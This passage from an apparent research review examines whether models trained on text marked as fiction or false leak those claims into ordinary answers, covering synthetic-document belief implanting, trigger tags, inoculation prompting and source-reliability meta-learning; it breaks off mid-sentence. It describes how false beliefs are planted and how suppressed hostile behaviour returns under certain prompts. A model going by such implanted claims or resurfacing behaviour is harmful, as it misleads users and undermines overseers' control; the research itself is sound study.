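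The tie holds only once training has fitted both years. Early in training, each text from 2010 pushes the weight on s towards Real Madrid and each text from 2020 pushes it towards Juventus, so the model's answer to an undated prompt favours whichever year has more texts. Real training data also contain undated sentences about Ronaldo, which directly teach the model what to answer when no date is given. Both effects should favour the period with the most coverage over the most recent one.

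For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They asked models these questions without specifying a year. LLaMA-2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019 and were scattered over many other years. The researchers suspect that recent years were less well represented in the data.

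LLaMA-2 had stored answers from several periods, and finetuning changed which period it drew on when a question didn't specify one. Researchers finetuned it on a few thousand undated questions, paired with the answers that were right in a chosen year. They selected questions for which the model could already sometimes produce those answers. On new questions, drawn from different Wikipedia pages, finetuning towards 2022 raised the model's score for that year by up to 62%, and finetuning towards 2010 raised its score for that year to as much as 2.8 times the original.

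If frames behave like time periods, a model's answer to an unframed question depends both on how it stored the framed claim and on what unframed training text has taught it to draw on by default. A strong marker in the stored key would then not be enough to prevent leakage. The analogy is limited because Zhao and colleagues used questions to which the model knew several answers. If a model has seen a claim only in framed text, it may have no competing answer stored for a different default to select.

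Wording that asks for the latest answer doesn't reliably produce it either. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of the open model OLMo2, with training data up to 2023, on 18 recurring facts such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. Before instruction training, the models gave the current answer to 4% of the prompts and a formerly correct one to 81%. After instruction training, they declined to answer 54% of the time. Using the cue "most recent" also requires knowing the current date and which stored answer is the latest.

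The same study shows that a cue can change a model's answers about its situation without changing other behaviour that should follow from them. The researchers finetuned a small OLMo2 model on system prompts that stated the current year, then tested it with prompts of that kind. When asked for the year, it answered correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years. They also had it continue phrases such as "In 1995 there", which should be followed by "will" rather than "was" if the stated year is 1988. The year at which its continuations switched from past to future tense matched the stated year only 1.7% of the time. The best result among the other models tested was 53.3%, from Qwen3.5-27B. A model might similarly recognise a frame marker in its prompt and still complete sentences using associations it learned without regard to the marker.

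A closer parallel to a framed claim would be a new fact that always appears with the same year. Suppose one group of models trains on many documents saying that a novelist won an invented annual prize in 2014, and on nothing else about the prize. These models could sensibly name the novelist when asked who won the prize with no year given, since they know of no other winner. But if they also name the novelist when asked who won in 2017, they have linked the prize to the winner without making that link depend on the year. A second group could train on the same documents plus the winners for a few other years, but not 2017. If only the first group gives the 2014 winner for 2017, the dependence on the year comes from contrasts in the training data, and models would probably not learn a similar dependence on a fiction or falsehood marker without such contrasts.

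## When a frame does keep a claim out of ordinary answers

Slocum and colleagues found one frame that kept false claims out of ordinary answers, without using contrast documents about those claims. They finetuned Llama on synthetic chats that opened with a system prompt, the instructions a chat model receives before the user's first message. The system prompt contained the whole false story, labeled it false, and instructed the model to pretend during the conversation that it was true. When the researchers removed the system prompt and asked their usual questions, the model no longer showed belief in the claims, whether plausible or egregious.

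The same instruction worked less well at the top of plain documents. It completely blocked the egregious claims and substantially lowered belief on the test in which the model compares full descriptions of the true and false states of affairs, but it did not block some of the more plausible claims.

The chat format alone can't explain why the chats failed to implant the claims. Unlabelled synthetic chats implanted them about as well as documents did, as long as the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's words. Chats that opened with a warning also implanted all but the egregious claims.

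It is also unlikely that the model had stored the claims but couldn't recall them in the format of the test questions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* that such failures can be severe. They taught a small model, Pythia-410M, invented facts in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y". It could then complete that sentence almost every time, but it never gave the capital after "- Capital of X:". A second copy, which had first been trained on other facts in five different formats, gave the capital 97.7% of the time after the same training on the new facts. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, however, both the training texts and the test questions were chats, so the format should have helped recall.

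### A tag that states the claim

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, by Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger, describes a second case. They wanted a single model that would accept any claim placed in a special tag. They finetuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 497,460 synthetic documents about 1,025 claims. Each document followed a system prompt that gave its claim inside a tag labelled "facts", and they computed the loss only on the document. About 6% of the training examples were chats, including ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim in the tag, paired with the original model's answers.

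The tag presents its contents as true, so it is not a frame. But like a frame marker, it appears with the claim in training and is missing from an ordinary question.

The researchers tried three learning rates, which set the size of each training step. At all three, belief in claims inside the tag reached the same level within 64 steps. Belief without the tag stayed at the untrained model's level throughout at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ but rose at 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, so they chose the lowest rate.

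This could mean that the model confined the claims to tagged text, but Sutradhar and Roger do not say whether the model had trained on the claims in this test or whether these runs included the untagged chats. If it had not trained on the claims, it had none to leak, and the rise at higher rates would mean that it had become more willing to accept false claims in general.

Another comparison used the same three learning rates and varied the training mixture. Models trained on documents alone accepted claims without the tag 0.56 of the time at the lowest learning rate, and 0.67 and 0.77 at the higher ones. A low learning rate is therefore not enough by itself. However, these figures may also reflect a general willingness to accept false claims. The researchers compare them with 0.10 for models that each trained on one claim without a tag. The 0.10 presumably refers to claims those models had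 not trained on, because each would state its own claim far more often.

A measurement of the model's internal activations supports the same conclusion. The researchers translated activations in the middle layers into words and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" or "wrong". For false statements inside the tag, the average count fell from 1.46 in the original model to almost zero in the trained models. For false statements in a system prompt without the tag, it fell from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Training with the tag therefore also changed how the model processed false statements outside it.

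### Telling real things from fictional ones

Sutradhar and Roger also tested whether training had damaged the model's ability to tell what exists from what doesn't. Their results are relevant to a common-sense objection to premise 2. Language models train on a lot of fiction, so if they stored claims regardless of the frame, they should treat Hogwarts as a real school.

The test asks whether an entity e is real or fictional, starts the answer with "It is", and compares the probabilities of the two possible next words:

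p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

The researchers averaged p(e) over three wordings and three system prompts. They used two sets of 24 pairs, and each pair matched a fictional entity with a real one. One set contains famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, paired with Eton College. The other contains names they made up, such as the mineral orrenite, paired with olivine. Separation is the average p(e) for the real entities minus the average for the fictional ones, so a score of 1 is perfect. The single-claim results are averages over 25 models, each trained on 10,000 untagged documents about one claim.

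| Fictional entities | Model | p(e), real entities | p(e), fictional entities | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous | Single-claim | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Famous | Tagged documents | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |
| Made up for the test | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Made up for the test | Single-claim | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Made up for the test | Tagged documents | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

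The original model almost never treats famous fiction as real. This doesn't refute premise 2, because Hogwarts also appears outside framed text. Encyclopedia articles, film reviews and interviews with the author all describe it as a school in a series of novels. These contrast documents contain the answer to the test question, so even a network that stored every sentence without its frame would have learned from them that Hogwarts is fictional. If the three premises hold, the model should make errors about details that appear in a novel but that no other text corrects, such as an invented street in a real city. The test includes no such details.

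The original model also put the average probability that the made-up names were real at 0.008, although it had presumably never seen them. A model can therefore answer "fictional" without remembering any frame.

Training on single claims raised the probability from 0.008 to 0.343 for made-up names, but only from 0.002 to 0.063 for famous fiction. The two shifts are closer in log-odds, at roughly 4.2 and 3.5, so much of the difference in probability comes from the starting points. The same may be true for plausible and egregious claims. The model trained on tagged documents shifted less, by about 2.8 and 1.5 in log-odds, although it had trained on about 50 times as many documents. The untagged chats may have limited the shift as much as the tag did.

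### Four possible explanations

Several things could keep a claim out of ordinary answers after training of this kind:

- A role-playing persona absorbs the update, and the model's ordinary way of answering stays the same.
- The prompt already supplies the claim, so the model makes few errors from which to learn it.
- Examples without the marker act as contrast.
- The updates are small enough that any leakage doesn't change the answers.

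If a persona absorbs the update, the network stores the claim in a way that depends on the frame, so premise 2 is false for that frame. Premise 2 could still be true if the prompt supplies the claim or if the updates are small.

### When the prompt already supplies the claim

Let p be the probability the model gives to the next token of the claim. The logit is the raw score that the model turns into this probability, and the gradient of log p with respect to the logit is 1 − p. Suppose p is 0.05 without the system prompt, so the gradient is 0.95. If the system prompt states the claim and raises p to 0.95, the gradient is 0.05, which is 19 times smaller.

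That ratio describes only the start of training, because ordinary training raises p, which shrinks the gradient. Over a whole run, the total rise in log-odds is a better guide. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.99 adds about 7.5 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds about 1.7. Suppose that 80% of the rise carries over to ordinary answers, where the claim also starts at 5%. Without the claim in the prompt, training would raise the probability there to 96%. With the claim in the prompt, training would raise it to only about 16%. The model would then usually avoid the claim in ordinary answers, even though it stored the claim largely without regard to the frame.

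*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) provides direct evidence that stating a claim at the start of a training text can stop a model from learning it. The researchers wrote 75 invented news items, one of which said that mathematicians had defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y. A model learned the news best when it first wrote questions about an item, answered them with the item in view, and then trained on the questions and answers alone. When the researchers put a short exchange stating the news before each question, the model learned almost nothing, even though the news wasn't marked as false or as pretence. This happened in every model they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

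In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect for habits. They finetuned GPT-4.1 to answer school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. In one version, every training example had the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish". When tested without that prompt, the finetuned model answered in English, though often still in capitals.

The content of the prompt mattered. In another experiment, the researchers finetuned models on insecure code, which can make a model express hostile views on unrelated subjects. A prompt that described the assistant as malicious, or its code as subtly faulty, greatly reduced this side effect. A meaningless string of characters did not, and neither did a similar prompt that didn't mention faults. This suggests that not every constant marker is enough to keep a behaviour out of ordinary answers.

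They also trained a Qwen model to answer in Spanish whenever the system prompt was "You are Bob". Afterwards, "You are Bob" kept the habit from spreading about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. A name they had linked to capital letters in the same way had a weaker effect.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how much of a response such a prompt accounts for. It compares the probability of a response y to an input x with and without the prompt, before training:

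A = log π₀(y | x, C_s) − log π₀(y | x, C₀),

where π₀ is the untrained model, C_s the context with the prompt and C₀ a neutral context. The larger A is, the less of the behaviour training has to add. A second paper with the title *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, assumes that the training data favour a certain level of a trait, whatever the prompt. If the prompt already produces that level, training has nothing to change. If it produces more, training reduces the trait.

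This explanation also fits the earlier experiment with medical textbooks, in which the model still learned the facts. The words "medical textbook" help a model predict medical topics but not particular medical facts. Similarly, a general warning that a text is false doesn't help it predict the claim that Roman concrete absorbs methane.

The results with claim-specific disclaimers are harder to explain. These disclaimers summarized the false story, which should have made its claims easy to predict, yet the more plausible claims still appeared in the model's ordinary answers.

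One possible reason is that the loss covered the summary. In that case, training still rewarded the model, once in every document, for predicting the claim before anything had stated it. The disclaimer would only have moved the learning from the body of the document to its heading. Slocum and colleagues do not specify whether the loss covered the disclaimers. In separate experiments, they excluded longer openings from the loss, such as a summary of the document or its first third. Some of these changes weakened belief, as we would expect if a summary weakens belief only when the loss excludes it.

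The claim may also be less predictable after a disclaimer than after an instruction to pretend, because a text that denies a claim rarely goes on to assert it, whereas a chat model usually follows instructions. Without any finetuning, Llama gave the false answers to open-ended questions when told to pretend, but did so much less often when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. After a few thousand documents, though, the model should have learned that the text asserts the claim after the disclaimer, so this difference would matter mainly early in training. If the loss did not cover the summaries, making a claim predictable is not enough to keep it out of ordinary answers, and the instruction to pretend must have some further effect.

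### A persona that absorbs the update

Slocum and colleagues suggest that when the model pretends, training changes a role-playing part of it and leaves its ordinary, truthful character unchanged. This would explain why the instruction worked better in chats than in documents, since a chat has an assistant that can follow an instruction to play a role and a document does not.

Experiments by Jang and colleagues suggest how this could work. During training, they moved the model's internal state just before the answer towards the state that a different form of request produces. When they tested the model without this change, its recall through a form it had never trained on had risen from 2.4% to 94.3%. An instruction to pretend might also shift this state in every training chat, so that the model gives the claim only when its state is similar. An ordinary question would not produce that state.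 However, putting 30 tokens of unrelated text before a request did not change which forms worked in their experiments, so the instruction would need a stronger effect than ordinary earlier text.

If a persona has absorbed the claims, they should return when a prompt brings the persona back. Suppressed behaviours do return this way. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code with a protective prompt could still give hostile answers when given a short system prompt about writing code. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of a suppressed behaviour when they produce internal states closer to those of the training prompt. Similarity between these states predicted the effect better than similarity between the prompts' texts.

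The meaning of the prompt may not fully control when a behaviour returns. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models trained on risky advice with a special "quarantine" token in the system prompt. Bad behaviour returned when a prompt described the assistant as "in quarantine mode". It often returned even when the prompt negated the original instruction or replaced the token with an English synonym. The strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

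These results show that a model can learn a behaviour and express it only in some contexts, but they do not concern factual claims. To test this with claims, researchers could give the model trained on the pretend chats a system prompt that asks it to pretend but leaves out the story. If the model then describes methane-absorbing concrete, it learned the claim but states it only when told to pretend. If it doesn't, it may have learned little about the claim. Two further training runs could test the two parts of the original prompt separately. One would state the story as fact, without mentioning pretending, and the other would tell the model to pretend without giving the story.

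### Untagged examples and smaller updates

Contrast is a poor explanation for the pretend chats, because they all included the instruction. It may matter more for the tagged documents, since Sutradhar and Roger added ordinary chats after finding that models trained on documents alone accepted many claims when the tag was missing. Most of these chats were unrelated to the false claims, but they could still have taught the model to answer as it did before whenever the tag was missing, including on subjects the chats did not cover.

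Tan and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers, and it then used Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only, the model answered in French when tested without the prompt. When they added the corresponding prompt to the French examples instead, the model answered in Spanish, again without a prompt. In both cases, the model learned its default language from the contrasting examples, which had no prompt.

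Smaller updates don't necessarily make a model more selective about what it stores. In the formula for a single training step, the learning rate multiplies the effect both with and without the marker, so it cancels out of the leakage ratio. But a lower rate can make leakage harder to see. The original Qwen model already went along with 30% of new claims when they appeared in the tag, so it needed little training to accept more of them. Suppose that without the tag a claim starts with a probability of 2%, or log-odds of −4. If training at the lowest rate adds 1.5 to the log-odds, the probability rises to only 8%. Doubling the rate would raise it to 27%, and doubling it again to 88%.

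The length of training matters for the same reason. With 64 examples per step and the main training mixture, 64 steps would cover only about four documents per claim. If small updates are the whole explanation, longer training at the lowest learning rate should eventually raise belief without the tag too. That belief should stay low however long training continues if the contrast with untagged chats is what holds it down.

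## Whether models learn to discount text by its source

Ordinary chats may have taught Sutradhar and Roger's model what to answer when the tag was missing. Training data can also contain more general evidence about which sources to rely on. Suppose statements from one website usually agree with other documents, and statements from another usually don't. A model will predict those other documents better if it carries over more from the first website than from the second. It might then treat new pages from the two websites differently, even on subjects that no other document covers. If frame markers worked the same way, contrast documents about some subjects would limit the leakage of framed claims about all other subjects.

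This would be a case of implicit meta-learning, in which ordinary training changes how much a model learns from later text, depending on cues in that text. "Meta-learning" usually refers to algorithms designed to make later learning more effective, but here the change is a by-product of predicting the next token.

### Two random tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model on text from two invented sources, one reliable and one not. They took the 4,000 most popular people in a biographical database and wrote six questions about each, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced most of the names with random strings, called aliases. If Cleopatra's alias were "xyz", a training text would read "Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen". Other training texts, called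 definitions, linked an alias to a name and included a tag representing the source. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", the tag is "qwerty", which stands for a random string of six characters.

The training answers about an alias were true of the person named in its definition if the definition had the reliable tag, and false if it had the unreliable one. For example, when an unreliable definition linked "abc" to Socrates, none of the answers about "abc" were true of Socrates. The tags had no prior meaning, and definitions and answers always came in separate texts, so the model could learn which tag to rely on only by comparing definitions with answers across texts.

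| Training stage | Tag on the definition | People | Questions in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reliable | 1,000 | Yes, with answers that fit the definition |
| First | Unreliable | 1,000 | Yes, with answers that contradict it |
| First | No definition | 400 | Yes |
| Second | Reliable | 320 | No |
| Second | Unreliable | 320 | No |
| Second | New | 320 | No |

Another 400 people kept their real names in the first stage, and 240 appeared only in the tests. The researchers finetuned the open model Pythia-2.8B for 20 passes over the first set of texts, then 10 over the second. They repeated this with 20 random seeds, each with new aliases, tags and groups of people.

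The second stage tests for meta-learning. It contains only definitions, all about new people and aliases. The loss rewards predicting the name at the end of each definition, whichever tag precedes it, so it does not train the model to treat the tags differently. Afterwards, the researchers asked all six questions about each new alias, without any tag, and measured exact match, the share of answers that matched an accepted answer. Accepted answers were those true of the person named in the definition.

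The model answered questions better about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The researchers call the differences small but significant, and give the scores only in a plot. Training losses on the two kinds of definition were practically identical, but the model used the ones tagged reliable more when it answered questions. The loss again did not determine the unframed answers, which is consistent with premise 1. But a meaningless marker changed how much the model used a claim when the marker was absent, which counts against any version of premise 2 in which markers have no effect on such answers.

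The first stage shows that the effect is limited. Reliable definitions helped the model answer questions that the researchers had held back from training. It did slightly worse with unreliable definitions than with none, so it had partly absorbed them, even though the training data contained five answers about each of those aliases that contradicted its definition. The researchers suspect that seeing the alias and the name side by side was enough for the model to associate them.

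### How far the effect reaches

Scores were lower on direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?", but the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was larger. On these questions, definitions with the new tag, which the model had not seen in the first stage, produced better answers than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result, and it reversed when they trained on both sets of texts together. If the new tag is the baseline, the first stage made the model rely less on definitions with either of the other tags when answering these questions, and least on those with the unreliable tag.

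The researchers also made the tags less consistent. They used α for the share of aliases whose tag correctly indicated whether the definition fitted the answers. At α = 0.5 the tag carried no information, and the model relied more on definitions that fitted the answers better. At α = 0.95 the tag mattered more than the fit. The model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on answers about those same aliases. A model may therefore accept occasional falsehoods from a source that is usually right.

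*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern for cues in the prompt. It describes finetuning Qwen3 on questions with an annotation that had a set probability of marking the right answer. The more reliable the annotation was in training, the more often the model followed a misleading one. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81–87% when the training annotation was right half the time to 32–41% when it was more reliable.

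The order of words within a definition mattered too. When the alias came after the name, the model did very poorly on direct questions and the tags made no difference. This is consistent with the "reversal curse", the tendency of models trained on "A is B" not to learn "B is A".

In the order alias, name, tag, the tag resembles a retraction in the last line of a hoax. The choice of tag made no difference to answers to direct questions, but a weaker, statistically clear difference remained on questions like those in the first stage. The loss on the name is the same whichever tag follows, so this difference must have come from elsewhere. Learning to predict the tag may also change the weights, and do so differently for each tag.

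In the test closest to a real frame marker, the researchers skipped the first stage and finetuned the model only on definitions, with "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model used the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements when answering direct questions, but not when answering questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived. Its existing knowledge of the word "not" therefore did not reliably keep a denied claim from influencing its answers. However, this model had not practiced answering questions about aliases, so its scores on attributes may have been too low for a difference to show.

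When the researchers put each definition directly before the question, the model learned to rely on reliable definitions and ignore unreliable ones, and it did the same with new aliases. It could therefore discount a source better when the source's text was in the prompt than when that text had appeared only in training.

The effect also appeared in Llama-2 and, more weakly, with questions about films and books. Outside language, it appeared in an image network trained on grids of handwritten digits, once there were at least 50 pairs of grids and labels. It also appeared in a very small transformer that the researchers trained from scratch to answer whether an alias's number was in a list. But when they gave this transformer more training questions per alias, its accuracy rose to about 99% and the definitions stopped making a difference. Facts that many other documents already establish may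 therefore teach a model little about which sources to rely on.

### Gradient alignment

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two explanations, which could both be true. One concerns the training steps. By the formula for a single step, a model discounts a source only if g_F · g_U, the overlap between the gradients of a framed text and an unframed question, is smaller for that source's texts. The first stage may create this difference, because aligning the gradients of reliable definitions with those of their questions makes the training answers easier to predict, while aligning the gradients of unreliable definitions with those of their questions makes the answers harder to predict. New definitions would then have the alignment associated with their tag.

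To test this, the researchers measured gradients for the second-stage people while the model was still training only on the first stage. They averaged the similarity between each definition and its questions:

E[ρ] = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ ρ(∇Defᵢ, ∇QAᵢⱼ).

Here n is the number of definitions, k the number of questions about each, and ρ a measure of similarity. Both the inner product and the cosine similarity were higher for the reliable tag. The model had not yet trained on any of these definitions, so the first stage had already changed what it would learn from them.

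A third measure, squared distance, showed no effect or even the opposite one. The researchers attribute this to the greater length of the gradients for the reliable tag, and a little algebra shows how that can happen:

|g_F − g_U|² = |g_F|² + |g_U|² − 2 g_F · g_U.

If two gradients of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.2, their inner product is 0.2 and their squared distance is 1.6. If both lengths rise to 1.2 and the similarity rises to 0.3, the inner product more than doubles, to 0.43, but the squared distance also rises, to about 2.0. The effect of a training step on the answer depends on the inner product, so the result for distance does little to weaken the explanation.

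It is less clear why the gradients become aligned. The researchers point to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. According to earlier work they cite, this method tends to reach weights at which different batches have similar gradients, and the tendency weakens as batches grow. In their experiments, the difference between the tags also shrank with larger batches, and it effectively disappeared when a batch of about 16,000 texts covered nearly the whole dataset. But the model's scores fell on every group of questions, so the larger batches may simply have made it learn less. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the trend also showed signs of reversing at the smallest batch size, 32.

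### Selective retrieval

The other explanation is that the model learns which definitions to use when it answers. In the first stage, it might store definitions with the two tags in slightly different ways and learn to retrieve only the reliable ones. It would then store each new definition like earlier ones with the same tag, and use it only if that tag had marked reliable definitions.

If the model checks a claim's source in this way, its activations should contain information about the tag when it processes a question about an alias. The researchers trained two linear probes on those activations, one to detect which tag the alias's definition had used and the other to detect whether the alias had a definition at all. Both probes succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definitions, but neither did when the definitions had the standard order of tag, alias and name.

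The two tags affected the model's answers even in the standard order. If the model were looking up each name's tag to decide whether to use or withhold the name, it would need an internal difference between the two cases. The probes found none, which is evidence against a lookup. It isn't conclusive, because the model could represent the tag in a form that a linear probe can't detect. But probes can detect some information about a model's training history. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that activations linearly encode how recently a model encountered something in training.

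The researchers consider a refined version, in which the model retrieves names only from where it stores reliable definitions and gets random noise for every other alias. They find this plausible but can't see why a probe would then fail to distinguish noise from a stored name. In a post with the same title as the paper, Krasheninnikov (2024) calls selective retrieval "wrong / incomplete as stated".

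The linear memory suggests how a tag could matter without any lookup. With a marker of strength a, the leakage is 1/(1 + a²). If the first stage gave the unreliable tag a larger a than the reliable one, the model could predict names equally well after either tag but, when the tag was missing, produce fewer of the names learned with the unreliable tag. This would happen because the question's key overlapped less with the stored key, and the model's state would not need to identify the source. This would fit the equal training losses and the failed probes, though the experiments do not measure a directly.

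Such a discount would also suit fiction. A model has to learn what happens in novels to predict them well, so learning less from them would raise its loss. With lower leakage, the model could still draw on the story when a prompt mentions the novel, but would be less likely to draw on it elsewhere.

### Source labels in pretraining

Other experiments put source labels into a model's original training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies. One eighth of the text described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest, which they call junk, described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared at most once. The junk cut the model's capacity for the repeated facts by up to a factor of 20, compared with training on those facts alone. When every biography of a repeated person began with the same special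 token, capacity fell only by a factor of 2. With 300 exposures instead of 100, capacity fell by a factor of 3 without the token and did not fall with it.

The model had to learn from the training data that facts after the token tend to recur. Storing those facts lowers later loss, while storing facts about a person who never appears again does not. When the junk data covered only 1,000 people, repeated many times, it did no harm even without the token. Every biography is invented, so "useful" here means frequently repeated rather than true, and a false claim repeated on thousands of web pages would also be useful in this sense.

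Gao and colleagues trained models on web pages marked with the site's address, and the meaning of the label also mattered little. When they replaced each address with a random string, the average score on ten tests stayed at 56.7, which suggests that the labels helped by grouping pages from the same source. Keeping only the ending of each address, such as "org", lowered the average to 56.2. They suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or may just organise its knowledge better without judging the quality of the sources.

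They also found that addresses could change the trained model's answers. On a test of common-sense questions, given without worked examples, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia website, 53.6% with that of 4chan (a forum known for offensive content), and 54.7% with no address. The model had therefore learned to associate sources with different kinds of answer, but without an address it did not answer as well as it could.

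Higuchi and colleagues trained probes to identify which grammar had produced an unlabelled text. After five tokens, the probes did about as well as chance on models trained with three or five labels, and much better on a model trained without labels. Most of the gap disappeared after 50 to 100 tokens. These probes tested for the source of the prompt itself, whereas those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested for the source of a claim that the prompt didn't contain. Either kind of information could help a model answer an unframed question, the first by indicating that the user wants a factual answer and the second by indicating that a claim came from a bad source.

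In the experiment with random tags, the questions never had tags, even in training, so the model constantly practiced using definitions without them. This may be why the difference between the tags appeared in its answers to untagged questions. Gao and colleagues likewise had to include pages without addresses in training before their models did well without them.

Real training data rarely allow such a clear comparison between sources. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, points out that models often train on only one document at a time, and rarely on several about the same subject at once. The model with random tags did connect separate texts, but those texts were short, uniform and repeated 20 times. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only toy datasets.

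### Why credibility hardly mattered in finetuning

When Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims, the apparent credibility of the sources made almost no difference. This is compatible with the finding that models can learn to discount sources, because a tag in the other experiment became unreliable only when its definitions failed to predict the answers. The false documents about Roman concrete agreed with one another, and hardly anything else in the finetuning data contradicted them. Each document therefore helped the model predict the next, whether it cited a famous laboratory or an invented one. The same applies to documents that opened with a warning that their contents were false, since those contents still helped the model predict other documents during training.

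Each model in the credibility experiment also trained on only one version of the corpus, so a model that read reports from respected institutions did not also read contradictory reports from dubious ones. Any discount for dubious sources had to come from the original training, and after so much finetuning a modest discount would be as hard to detect as a modest effect of the warnings. Source cues may matter more when training texts disagree. *Formality is Favored* (2024) reports that models trained on conflicting information tend to learn the version in the more formal text.

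Models can be swayed by a source even when the prompt itself says the source is unreliable. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes giving models multiple-choice questions along with a recommended answer and a statement of how often the adviser is right. With four options, advice that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, and advice that is never right rules an option out. Gemma and Qwen models still moved substantially towards the recommended answer at both stated reliabilities. They also moved more when the stated reliability was 1% than when it was 5%.

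A source's record in the training data can also mislead. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could pass as reliable because so many texts seem to support them. What a novel says about a wizard helps a model predict the novel's sequels, reviews and fan pages, but not news reports. To discount fiction properly, a model would have to learn where a source's statements are useful as well as how often.

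Researchers could test whether a model learns to discount text headed "this is false" after accurate documents have contradicted other text under that heading. They could train one model on documents with the heading about a hundred subjects, together with accurate documents that contradict them, and then on documents with the heading alone about a new subject. A second model would get the same documents with the heading, but its accurate documents would be about unrelated subjects. If the first model repeated the claims about the new subject less often, it would have learned from the contradicted subjects to discount what follows the heading. If both models repeated them equally often, contradicting documents would protect a model only on the subjects they cover.

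## What the account predicts for larger models

Larger models might repeat claims from text marked as fiction or false less often, because they may represent the marker more distinctly and so keep answers that belong to the marked text separate from their other answers. But they might repeat these claims more often, because they need fewer documents to learn a claim. The three premises don't determine which effect is stronger, and comparing belief rates across models can support either conclusion, depending on how long each model trains.

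### Better separation and faster learning

In the linear memory, leakage is 1/(1 + a²), where a is the marker's strength. Suppose a is 0.3 in a smaller model and 1 in a larger one, so leakage falls from 0.92 to 0.5. In both models, the claim starts at log-odds of −4, with or without the marker. The larger model learns faster, so the same documents raise the claim's log-odds when it follows the marker by 10, compared with 4 in the smaller model.

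| Comparison | Model | Log-odds after the marker | Leakage | Probability without the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same documents | Smaller | 0 | 0.92 | 42% |
| Same documents | Larger | +6 | 0.5 | 73% |
| Same framed learning | Smaller | +4 | 0.92 | 97% |
| Same framed learning | Larger | +4 | 0.5 | 50% |

The account predicts that a larger model trained on the same framed documents will repeat the claim more often than a smaller one, although a smaller share of what it learned carries over to contexts without that framing. If both models train until they know the framed text equally well, the larger one should repeat the claim less often.

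A larger model may not have a larger *a*, which measures the marker's part of the key relative to the subject's, because it may represent both more richly. By premise 1, only contrast documents push the network to rely on the marker. When the training data contain them, a stronger marker helps a lot. With equal numbers of framed and unframed texts, the slow phase in which the two answers separate runs nearly nine times as fast at *a* = 1 as at *a* = 0.3. Size should therefore reduce leakage mainly where the training data contain contrast documents. Without them, a larger model is better able to separate the answers, but training doesn't push it to do so any more than it pushes a smaller one.

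### What a fiction flag would cost

Recording where each claim came from takes very little room, which weakens the simpler explanation that larger models have more room to do it. If a question has a million equally likely answers, storing the right one takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Marking the answer as fiction takes one more bit, which adds 5%, or 2.5% for a 40-bit claim.

The flag can be cheaper still. If only 2% of stored claims come from fiction, an efficient code needs on average

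−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

per claim, which is less than 1% of a 20-bit fact. One flag could also cover every claim from the same novel.

These percentages are the same at any model size. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates of about 2 and 3.6 bits of storage per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 800 million 20-bit facts, or about 760 million if each fact also had a one-bit flag. A model with 70 billion parameters could hold 7 billion facts, or about 6.7 billion with flags. Either model, if full, would have to give up about one fact in 21 to make room for the flags.

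Estimates of capacity also depend on training. The figure of 2 bits comes from models that saw each fact 1,000 times, and it drops to 1 bit with 100 exposures. Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too little. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures and found that the width a transformer needs to memorise N random facts grows only with the logarithm of N, for N between 45 and 49,920. Their parameter count excludes the table of word vectors, which grows with the number of entities, so storage takes more parameters than this result implies. Still, if capacity is larger than people thought, lack of room is an even weaker explanation for leakage.

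A flag matters only if the network uses it when answering, and learning to use it may be much harder than storing one bit.

### Learning from rare contrast documents

A small network can fail to learn a distinction that it has the capacity to represent. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, some much rarer than others. They define the utility of a feature as

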